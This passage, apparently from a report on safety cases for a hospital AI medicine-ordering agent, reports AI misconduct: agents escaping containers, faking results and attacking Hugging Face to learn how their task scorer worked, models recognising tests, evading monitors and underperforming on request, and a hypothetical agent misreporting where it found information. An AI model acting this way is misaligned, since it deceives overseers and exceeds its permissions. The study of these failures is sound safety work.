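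The plan depends on its author foreseeing what might go wrong. A manufacturer retraining a device that recognises one disease can choose suitable tests because the device's job stays the same. But a new general-purpose model may have abilities or behaviours that its predecessor lacked. A model with GPT-6.1 Astra's faults would have passed if the plan had tested only the accuracy of orders. The hospital should therefore treat any marked change in the model's general abilities as outside the plan, even if the new model passes every test.

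### Auditing the update process

UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates for vehicles, including cars, lorries and trailers. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system (its procedures for preparing, recording and delivering updates). If the system passes, the manufacturer receives a certificate valid for up to three years, and the authority may check at any time that the system still complies, according to SecureWorld.

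UL Solutions, a company that tests and certifies products, describes two of the regulation's practical requirements. The vehicle must have a readable identification number that links its software to its approval, and the previous version must be recoverable if an update fails or stops halfway. Both would be useful for an AI agent. A reliable identifier would overcome the main weakness of the hospital's hourly version check, and restoring the previous version would let the pharmacy undo a bad update in minutes. The hospital, however, could do this only if the developer kept the old model running.

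Auditing the process avoids the problem of slow evidence because the auditor does not have to judge how each version behaves. But this also means that a company can pass the audit by documenting, numbering and delivering an update perfectly, even if the update makes its product worse. At one release every 60 days, a company would release 18 new models during a three-year certificate. The audit would give the hospital good evidence that it will hear about a change and can reverse it, but the hospital would still need evidence about the change itself.

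### Freezing, staged rollout and expiry

A hospital that wants to avoid this could freeze its agent at one version. Its evidence would then accumulate, and three years of clean orders would give it the 219,000 it needs. This is an attractive choice for a narrow task, and no hospital has to adopt every release.

An agent whose model is frozen can become less secure as attackers learn new techniques, so a claim in its safety case that was true at deployment may later be false. UL Solutions points out that a vehicle may likewise be secure when it goes into production but not a year later. If somebody published a way to hide instructions in discharge letters that made the old model order the wrong drug, the hospital's clean trials would not show that the agent could resist the attack, because none of them had included such a letter. The hospital would also miss improvements in later models' resistance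 to attack.

The hospital can reduce this burden by keeping the system's parts separate. The operating system, the harness and the software that enforces the dose limit can then get security fixes without a change to the model, and each fix needs only a small change-impact analysis. If the flaw is in the model, the hospital can stop the agent from reading outside documents while staff test a replacement. This would be inconvenient for a week, but safer than leaving the flaw open or installing an untested model overnight.

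Staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites two updates that caused enormous losses. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. A trial on a small fraction of the computers or trades would probably have exposed either fault.

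The hospital could begin by letting the new model draft orders that nobody uses, while the old one continues to place the real orders. The new model could then place 5% of the orders for a month. If 1 in 100 of its orders were dangerous, it would place about three dangerous orders instead of the 60 expected from a full rollout, and the pharmacists would probably catch them all. But 5% of a month's orders is 300, so finding no dangerous orders would show only that their rate is below about 1 in 100. A staged rollout finds common faults while limiting the harm they do, but it cannot replace the trials for rare ones. It also leaves most of the hospital on the old version for longer, which is a drawback if the update fixes a security flaw.

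An expiry date makes somebody reconsider the evidence even when nobody has reported a problem. Srivastava suggests a limit of 90 days for the highest-priority systems, and does not allow an authorisation to outlast the evidence behind it. A change of model must still end the authorisation, because otherwise a model that arrived on day 60 could run for 30 days on its predecessor's evidence.

Automatic expiry puts the burden of proof back on the people who want the agent to continue, because the agent stops unless they can justify renewing its authorisation. The rule works only if the hospital can manage without the agent. If the pharmacy has cut staff because the agent does so much of the work, there may be nobody to handle orders by hand when the authorisation lapses, and the chief executive will be under pressure to renew it regardless of the evidence. The hospital would need to repeat its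 half-day drill before each expiry date, with the staff it has then.

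## Failures that cannot be seen or explained

An expiry date makes the hospital review its evidence, but that evidence includes only the failures that somebody noticed. People call AI systems "opaque" for at least three reasons, and each damages a different part of a safety case. A failure is unnoticed if nobody detects it when it happens. It is unexplained if people know about it but cannot find its cause. It is hidden if the model misreports what it did or behaves better when somebody is checking. A failure can be hidden in this sense whether or not the model intends to deceive anyone, because the safety case's evidence is misleading either way.

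### Three failures of the medicine agent

Suppose a patient's treatment plan after a hip operation includes a blood thinner, and the agent never orders it. The pharmacist only checks orders that have been placed, so she doesn't notice. The patient goes home and has a clot three weeks later, which staff blame on the surgery. Unnoticed failures like this undermine claims about error rates. If staff notice only one dangerous error in ten, 219,000 orders with no noticed errors show only that the error rate is below 1 in 7,300, and the hospital needs it to be below 1 in 73,000. The pharmacists' measured catch rate is misleading too, because it comes from planting faulty orders among the real ones, and nobody can plant a missing order. Once somebody has thought of this particular problem, the hospital could fix it with simple software that compares each day's orders with the treatment plans.

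Now suppose the agent orders methotrexate every day for a patient who should take it once a week, a mistake that can kill. The pharmacist stops the order. The notes were clear and the log is complete, but when an engineer runs the same notes through the agent 1,000 times, every order is correct. The chance of an error on those notes could still be as high as 1 in 333. The claim about the error rate still holds, because a stopped order counts as one error whatever caused it. But the unexplained failure undermines the claims that the hospital has corrected the problem and that its list of hazards is complete. The hospital also can't tell which other patients are at risk.

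For a hidden failure, suppose the agent again uses a doctor's open account to look up an allergy, but this time tells the pharmacist that it found the information in the notes. The order is correct, so the pharmacist approves it. This failure undermines every claim that relies on the agent's reports of its work, or on the assumption that it behaves on the wards as it did in the trials. It is the worst of the three for a safety case because it weakens evidence the hospital had counted in the agent's favour.

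### Why safety engineers look for causes

Hazard analysis traces the paths by which harm could occur. For the patient to take methotrexate daily, the agent must place the wrong order, the dose-limit software must accept it, the pharmacist must miss it and a nurse must give the drug. Engineers ask what could make each step go wrong and add a safeguard at that step. They also need to know which steps could go wrong for the same reason. If the agent misread a doctor's abbreviation, the pharmacist may misread it too, but if the agent mixed up two patients, the pharmacist has a good chance of noticing. Engineers who don't know why the agent placed the wrong order can't tell which safeguards would have helped.

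Knowing the cause of a failure also lets engineers justify a repair. In ordinary software, they can find the faulty instruction, show that it produces the failure, correct it, show that the failure no longer occurs, and search for the same mistake elsewhere.

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, shows what can happen when people try to fix a fault without establishing its cause. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, gave a patient a massive overdose in July 1985. The manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault. It suspected a small switch, modified it and claimed that the machine was now safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Four more overdoses followed. After two of them, in Tyler, Texas, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator reproduced the fault by editing the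 treatment settings quickly. AECL told hospitals to disable the key used for this editing, but a different software error caused the last of the overdoses in January 1987.

AI developers usually respond to a model's bad behaviour with more training. Suppose the developer trains the medicine agent's model on methotrexate cases, and the new version gets 1,000 out of 1,000 right. The model may have learned to check how often every drug should be taken, to be careful with methotrexate but not with other weekly drugs, or to be careful only with notes that look like the developer's tests. All three would produce the same score. The hospital can claim that the error is now rare in cases like the ones tested, but it can't claim that the cause has gone. The hospital may also have lost a warning sign, because any remaining errors might not be as visible as the methotrexate error was.

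In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. In tests unlike the training examples, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself makes covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and nobody can say how much.

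METR wants outsiders to investigate the causes of serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. With a new model every 60 days, the investigation might finish after the model has been replaced, although its findings could still help show whether the successor has the same fault.

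### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by searching the reasoning the model writes before it answers, so they count only the cases where the model mentions the test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of such cases had risen from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run.

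Later measurements are higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra for three days in six simulated settings designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. These tests differed from those of 2025, so the figures don't form a single trend.

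In one of the settings, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests provide little evidence of how Astra behaves elsewhere, because Astra often recognised that it was being tested and Apollo had little time to test it. A fall from 36% to 0.17% would otherwise be strong evidence that Astra behaves better.

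OpenAI found less evaluation awareness when it simulated its staff's coding work using real past tasks. Astra showed it in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. Astra received 53% fewer serious warning flags than Sol across all cases, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had mentioned a test. Stated awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better result.

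Astra may also recognise tests without mentioning them. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that this is likely, because Astra solves difficult tasks with much less written reasoning than Sol and so would probably mention its suspicions less often too. The argument is plausible but hard to check by reading the reasoning, which would not mention a test whether Astra had missed it or had noticed it without saying so.

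The hospital can reduce the problem by making its tests look like ordinary work. Old patient records are real, so an agent has few clues that it is replaying them. Testers also block access to a record to see whether the agent stays within its permissions, and these trials are more artificial. The hospital could run some of them unannounced during normal shifts, with staff ready to step in, as it already does with planted errors for the pharmacists. Suppose it doesn't, and the agent behaves well in half of 300 staged trials only because it recognises them. The hospital then has 150 useful trials and doesn't know which ones they are.

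### When recorded reasoning becomes harder to monitor

A model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, is the best evidence most investigators have of why the model did something. A model's monitorability is how well a reader of this text, usually another AI model, can tell what the first model did and what influenced it. OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called reading chains of thought to monitor models valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

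On 3 September 2026, the day it released Astra, OpenAI stated in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the tests behind this statement, researchers change one thing in a task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the change affects the model's answers. A monitor then has to determine from the model's reasoning whether the change had an effect. Astra did worse than Sol mainly because it wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. In several tests, the gap largely closed when researchers compared passages of equal length.

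One exception that matters to the hospital involved health questions testing the influence of a patient's opinion. Astra's answers shifted with that opinion, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. A pharmacist who read such reasoning beside a medicine order could be reassured by an explanation that left out the real influence. Astra's final answers in this test acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so the pharmacist might learn more about it from the answer than from the reasoning.

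Other tests measured whether Astra could evade monitoring. When instructed to, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. In one test, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write much less. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. That caution is fair for the evasion results, but Astra was also harder to monitor in tests without that instruction.

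Astra can also control the form of its reasoning much better than Sol can. Forkast reports a rise from 16.1% to 60.9% on OpenAI's measure. This weakens a safety case, because reasoning that a model can shape on request is poorer evidence of how it reached its answer, though Forkast describes the rise as an improvement. Forkast also links Astra's less readable reasoning to its architecture, which repeats some internal steps without writing anything down. OpenAI is "quite confident" that the architecture did not cause the change in control, but it was still looking for the cause when it released the model.

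Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* predicts that within a year this kind of monitoring will very probably be inadequate for the purpose OpenAI now uses it for. This prediction is a guess, but a safety case that relies on readable reasoning should treat readability as a property of one model version and measure it again after every change.

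### What METR learned about the Hugging Face agents

The investigation of the July 2026 breach is the most thorough public attempt so far to explain why a large group of agents misbehaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined the transcripts of about 1,300 agents, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) supports some of its explanations much better than others.

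| Question | Answer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. | Strong. The investigators traced a random sample of messages and found nearly all of their senders among the transcripts. |
| Why did they join? | Of 100 agents that joined around the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the program that scored their tasks, or access to it. | Moderate. An AI model assigned the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. |
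| Did they know that the attack was outside their task? | They often wrote that it was. | Good evidence that this happened, but from small samples that give no reliable rate. |
| Did they falsify records? | At least 96 transcripts contain faked results, about 7%. | A minimum, because the search missed some known cases. |
| Did they try to deceive people? | The search found only rare and fairly weak signs. | Weak. Successful deception might leave no trace. |
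| What in their training led to this? | The investigators were not asked to find out. | None. |

The agents' reasoning shows why they attacked Hugging Face, which a log of their actions could not. Each task was to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of text as proof, but many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the proof without breaking in, but they expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject the proof. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how that check worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the proof and passed.

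This explanation is useful because it identifies things OpenAI could change, such as the impossible tasks and the shared software that let the agents communicate. But it doesn't explain why the agents were willing to attack another company once they had a reason to. One OpenAI researcher noted that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which might be part of the answer. To test that idea, the investigators would have to change the training or the instructions and run the agents again, but they could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

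The answers also depended on which records the investigators had. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators learned that agents had faked results only after receiving a much fuller set on their third visit. A hospital that reviewed only suspicious-looking orders could miss failures in the same way.

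The faked results are a particular problem for anyone who relies on logs. Agents had broken out of their containers, the software compartments meant to confine them, and taken control of part of the system that ran their commands. In one transcript, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious trials of this kind, and they argue that if agents had gone on to forge results on a large scale, there would probably be some intermediate cases. This is reasonable, but a safety case would be stronger if the log were kept where the agent could not reach it. The pharmacy system, for example, should keep its own record of orders instead of accepting the agent's.

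### Four arguments that need no explanation

If nobody can explain why an agent fails, a hospital may still be able to argue that the agent's failures will do little harm. It can make this argument in four main ways.

The hospital can limit what the agent can do. If the agent's account can't order methotrexate, the hospital doesn't need to know why the agent once got the dose wrong. This argument assumes that the list of dangerous acts is complete and that the agent can't get around the limit. A list of permitted drugs can't prevent an omission such as the missing blood thinner. The Hugging Face agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they shared a package manager that its makers had not designed to keep users apart. The hospital should check whether each barrier was designed for that purpose.

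It can also add independent checks, on the assumption that the agent and the check seldom fail on the same order. Suppose a second AI model replaces the pharmacist and misses 10% of planted errors. The planted errors come from failures that people already know about. If 20% of the agent's dangerous errors come from a misreading that both models share and nobody has noticed, the second model misses all of those and 10% of the rest:

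0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

If an agent makes one dangerous error in 73,000 orders, about 1 order in 261,000 would then seriously harm a patient, nearly three times the hospital's limit.

Experiments give good reason to expect shared errors. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested 27 versions of one program, each written separately by students at two universities. Two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times in a million tests, far more often than if their failures had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were highly correlated among the most accurate models, even those from different companies.

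The transcripts were too long for METR's three investigators to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This check was not independent, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code with a harmless description. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

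Agents may also fail to report each other. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what the others were doing, but no agent did. A pharmacist with the original notes, a second model from another company and a dose limit in ordinary software are less likely to miss the same error than three copies of one model. The hospital still has to measure how often these different checks fail together.

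A long record of operation is evidence in its own right, though any clean record has statistical limits. Relying on it means assuming that staff notice failures, that future work will resemble past work, and that one failure doesn't make others more likely. The last assumption is doubtful for agents that share a model or can communicate. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90% joined in. Statistically, that was closer to one failure than to hundreds of separate ones. A record of the same agents working alone would have given little warning. Clean records from 200 hospitals whose agents share a model are not 200 independent pieces of evidence.

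Finally, researchers can examine the model's internals, the numbers it computes while it works, instead of relying on what it writes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. Also in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and in some settings the model then misbehaved more often.

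These results are promising, but the argument assumes that researchers have correctly identified what an internal pattern represents, that it will represent the same thing in new situations and after retraining, and that they have found every pattern that matters. The four teams knew there was something to find and had information that a hospital would not have. For now, evidence from internals can strengthen a case by revealing a problem, but a search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

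### Shlegeris's objection

Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, doubts that AI developers should base their approach on safety engineering. An airliner is difficult to make safe because it has a huge number of parts. Engineers can understand and test each part, and the main question is whether failures will be rare enough in realistic conditions. An AI agent may have few parts, with fairly simple software around a model that nobody understands. The worst risks also come from adversaries, who may be people misusing the model or may be the model itself. Shlegeris thinks that methods for managing complexity are a poor guide to this problem, and that attempts to write safety cases that account for adversaries are still experimental.

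The objection is serious because ordinary probability calculations are misleading when the agent is an adversary. Suppose three independent barriers each let through 1 bad action in 100. An agent that makes mistakes at random gets past all three once in a million attempts. An agent that is looking for a way through and can test each barrier separately needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total. The hospital's estimate that only 1% of orders could do serious harm has the same weakness. It applies to an agent that orders what the treatment plans call for, but an agent trying to do harm could place the dangerous ones more often.

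The reply to Long, that a limit on consequences needs no theory of the agent, also answers much of this objection. If the hospital removes the drugs behind that 1% from the agent's account, neither a careless agent nor a malicious one can order them unless it can break into the pharmacy system. Engineers can test the system's security by attacking it themselves, as developers do for a control argument. Safety engineering gives them a way to set out the argument and find its gaps, even if the field's usual failure rates don't apply.

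The reply fails for an agent that can defeat the barriers, and for one that could do harm through its permitted work. For example, a company might use an agent to design safety tests for its next model. The agent could do harm by designing poor tests, and a list of permissions can't distinguish poor tests from good ones. A human expert might not see the difference either. OpenAI similarly argues that monitoring a model's actions can reveal a destructive act but often can't show whether poor work was deliberate.

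Shlegeris has since conceded that whoever writes a safety case need not treat the model as an adversary if they can show that it isn't one. For the agent that designs safety tests, the evidence would have to come from its behaviour in evaluations, its written reasoning and its internals. An adversarial model could distort its behaviour and written reasoning, and researchers cannot yet interpret a model's internals well enough to rule out that it is an adversary.

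## Whether safety cases can be trusted

An adversarial model could distort the evidence in a safety case. The people who write the case can distort it too, usually without meaning to, and the main objection to the method is about them:

1. An organisation that wants to run a system asks somebody to show that the system is safe.
2. People who set out to show something look for evidence in its favour and pass over evidence against it.
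3. Readers find the finished case more reassuring than its evidence justifies.
4. Safety cases therefore produce confidence that nobody has earned.

In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander call a safety activity "probatively blind" if it makes people more confident than what they learned from it justifies. A chief executive who had read a probatively blind safety case could be more dangerous to patients than one who had read nothing and was nervous.

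### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe as hot as 400 degrees, in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review, which reported in October 2009.

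*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) traces the Nimrod accident back over three decades. Designers had put fuel close to hot pipes, and the RAF grew used to leaks. The aircraft then flew more as they aged, while the Ministry of Defence was reorganising and saving money. *The Nimrod Review*, his original report, describes a target of cutting output costs by 20% in five years, which distracted people from airworthiness.

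The Nimrod aircraft's safety case was the ministry's one good chance to find the danger. BAE Systems and the ministry's Nimrod project team produced it between April 2001 and March 2005, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. It cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

BAE's engineers listed the fatal combination of fuel and hot pipe as hazard H73. But they left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", H73 among them, according to the copy of the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The review found that when BAE handed over the work in a PowerPoint session, it did not tell the ministry how much it had left undone. The project team had not read the reports carefully, and it later classed H73 as tolerable. QinetiQ approved the work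 without reading any of the reports. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base had taken part in the safety case, and few people there knew it existed.

This is strong evidence that a safety case can reassure people who should be worried. It is less clear that confirmation bias was the cause, although there was certainly some bias, because the review found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. Somebody had found the hazard and written it down, and the ministry would have missed it in a plain list too if nobody read the list. Haddon-Cave also concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident, so he blamed how people had used the method, not the method itself.

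He thought the same faults were common across the armed forces. Consultants wrote long documents in obscure language about aircraft they might never have seen, giving trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked that people had followed the process and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. Lord Cullen, whose Piper Alpha report had brought safety cases to the oil industry, heard much the same about railways during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999.

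Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He wanted each one to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He also took up advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, the York engineers behind change-impact analysis. They held that an author should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should say where more work is needed. The hospital could follow this by opening its case with the three most serious ways the medicine agent might still harm someone.

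ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, now lists the Nimrod shortcomings in its guide for inspectors, but excessive length has been harder to fix. According to Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*, offshore safety cases are 400 to 800 pages long, and very few of the workers they are meant to protect will ever read one.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that asking engineers to show that a system is safe leads them to interpret what they find as evidence that it is. She would have them try to show that it is unsafe, which is the purpose of hazard analysis. She also objects that people have become enthusiastic about safety cases without carefully evaluating whether they work.

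Psychologists have good evidence for the bias. In 1960, Peter Wason gave 29 students the sequence 2, 4, 6 and asked them to discover the rule behind it by proposing sequences of their own. Most tried sequences that fitted their first guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was that the numbers must increase, and only six students found it without first announcing a wrong one. Engineers with a legal duty may behave differently from students solving a puzzle, but the same bias could affect the hospital's safety case. Somebody who has to show that pharmacists catch the agent's errors might plant only the errors that come to mind, which are the ones everybody already looks for.

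Safety-case practitioners have three main replies. The first is that a proper case includes the hazard analysis that Leveson wants. This is true, but the team behind the Nimrod safety case had done one, and the pressure to finish came afterwards, when they had to decide what to do about the results.

A better reply is that somebody always judges the system safe, whether or not anyone writes down the reasons. Kelly (2011) notes that scattered evidence and an implicit argument make it hard to judge whether an assessment is complete, especially for a regulator who knows less about the product than its developer does. If the hospital approved its agent based on a folder of test results, the bias would remain, but critics would have no written inference to challenge.

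The third reply is that organisations can train people to resist the bias. Kelly describes seven traps for safety-case authors. One is the "apologetic" case, whose author explains away a fault because redesigning the system would cost too much. Another is a shortage of people with the skill to challenge assumptions. An experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston (1984) suggests what sort of instruction helps. They asked people with strong views on the death penalty to judge studies of whether it deters murder. Telling them to be fair and unbiased made no difference, but telling them to ask whether they would have rated the same study as highly if it had found the opposite largely removed the bias.

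Leveson seems right that writing a safety case biases the writer towards concluding that the system is safe. She has not shown that leaving out the argument would remove this bias, since a developer running a hazard analysis also wants to sell its product. But a written argument helps only if there are critics who have time to read it and some independence from the writer. The Nimrod safety case had a reader whose job was to review it independently, and this made no difference.

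### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

The most thorough search for evidence was a year-long, NASA-funded study by David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). ("Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers properties such as security.) The researchers reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They set out the evidence for and against each benefit claimed for the method, such as being more comprehensive than conventional approaches and organising information better. Most of the support was practitioners' experience and reasoning about why the method ought to work. Their experience counts for something, but practitioners would probably also have spoken well of the Nimrod case in 2005, so their approval is limited evidence that the method works.

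Buhl and colleagues, who recommend safety cases for AI, accept that there is little empirical evidence that they are effective. Researchers at York, where much of the method originated, make the same point in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* and ask which research methods and settings could feasibly produce the evidence. The offshore evaluation by Britain's Health and Safety Executive took its risk figures from the safety cases themselves, so those figures are not independent evidence that safety cases work.

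The evidence lacks a comparison between similar organisations that do and do not write safety cases. If 400 hospitals adopted the medicine agent, researchers could randomly assign half to write a full safety case and half to complete a checklist. If each checklist hospital seriously harmed one patient every ten years, and writing a case halved that rate, the checklist group would harm about 20 patients a year and the other group about 10. Researchers would need about 68 harmed patients in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That would take a little over two years, provided that staff noticed the harm and linked it to the agent.

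No such study is possible for disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha, which are too rare, or for an AI catastrophe, which has never happened. Researchers could instead give two groups of reviewers the same evidence containing the same serious flaw, presented to one group as a safety case and to the other as ordinary reports, and count how many in each group find the flaw. They could also record how often writing a safety case led somebody to change the system.

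Leveson's favourite alternative is SUBSAFE, a programme the US Navy created after the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people on board. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. This is also a before-and-after comparison, though, and submarines changed in many other ways over those decades. SUBSAFE concentrates on one hazard, flooding. It requires objective evidence about each part and each piece of work that keeps water out, and inspectors can check most of that evidence directly, whereas the hospital has no equivalent list of parts for a language model.

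### Recording doubts inside the case

If authors neglect evidence against their claims, one remedy is to make them write it down. Defeaters do this. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, built a method around them called eliminative argumentation. Its authors gain confidence in a claim by listing reasons to doubt it and removing them one at a time. They distinguish three kinds:

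| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example from the medicine agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | The agent ordered a lethal dose last Tuesday. |
| Undermining | The evidence | The person who judged the trial results was approving 20 orders a minute by the end. |
| Undercutting | The inference from evidence to claim | The trials were accurate, but they left out dialysis patients. |

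An undercutting defeater is the easiest to overlook, because every number in the report can be correct.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby go further in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). They want each step of an argument to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be. If the larger claim doesn't follow, the author has to add the missing claim. For example, the step from "clean trials" to "safe on the wards" needs the claim that the trials resembled the wards. Authors must also actively look for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. They may stop when they can credibly say that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Some doubts will survive, and authors must argue that the risk from these is small.

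Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. Take the hospital's three-month trial of 18,000 orders with nothing dangerous in it. An agent that places one dangerous order in 73,000, the most the hospital can accept when it counts on the pharmacists, would produce such a record with probability

e^(−18,000/73,000) ≈ 0.78

An agent ten times as bad as the limit would have a clean trial with probability 0.085. The acceptable agent is about nine times as likely to have one, so a clean record helps distinguish the two. But an agent only twice as bad as the limit would have a clean trial with probability 0.61, so the record barely distinguishes that agent from an acceptable one. An attendance list from a training course is even weaker evidence, because the hospital would have the same list whether or not the pharmacists had learned anything.

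This addresses the confirmation-bias objection, since an author can no longer offer a fact merely because it is consistent with the claim. But authors choose which defeaters to list, and the Nimrod team would probably not have listed "30 years of successful flying tells us little about an ageing fuel system". The number of defeaters removed is also easy to misread. Removing eight out of ten does not justify 80% confidence, because one of the other two may be enough to defeat the claim. Each recorded doubt also lengthens the safety case, which Haddon-Cave wanted people to be able to read.

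### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker might still want to know how likely the case is to be wrong, and for rare harms this can matter more than the risk calculated inside it. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident that at most 1 order in 730,000 seriously harms a patient, and thinks that if this is wrong, the true rate could be 1 in 7,300. The overall risk could then be as high as

0.95/730,000 + 0.05/7,300 ≈ 1/123,000

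This is six times the hospital's limit, and most of it comes from the 5% chance that the argument has failed. *Probing the Improbable* (Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, 2010) makes the general point.

The 95% is hard to reach. For the four inferences in the cyber template, 90% confidence in each gives 66% overall if the doubts are independent. If the reviewer doesn't know how the doubts are related, overall confidence could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. It is 60% if the four doubts of 10% add up to 40%, and 90% if all four inferences would fail together.

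*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA, examined a dozen techniques for calculating confidence in such arguments. The inventors had usually offered an example in which the answer looked reasonable, but had not tested the techniques by experiment or on past cases. Graydon and Holloway varied the examples and found that the techniques could give implausible answers. They concluded that nobody should use the techniques when deciding whether to field a critical system until the techniques have been validated.

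Combining confidence figures into a single number could mislead. A reviewer might be 95% confident that 19 of the 20 hazards in a safety case are controlled, but only 10% confident about the last. Averaging these figures gives 91%, which could suggest approving a system with one almost uncontrolled hazard. Multiplying them gives about 4%, which seems more sensible, but multiplication would also give only 36% if the reviewer were 95% confident about all 20.

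In *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and five co-authors tried to apply Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, though trying to helped them improve the case. They also suggested ways to decide which defeaters to investigate first and to explain confidence in a case to executives.

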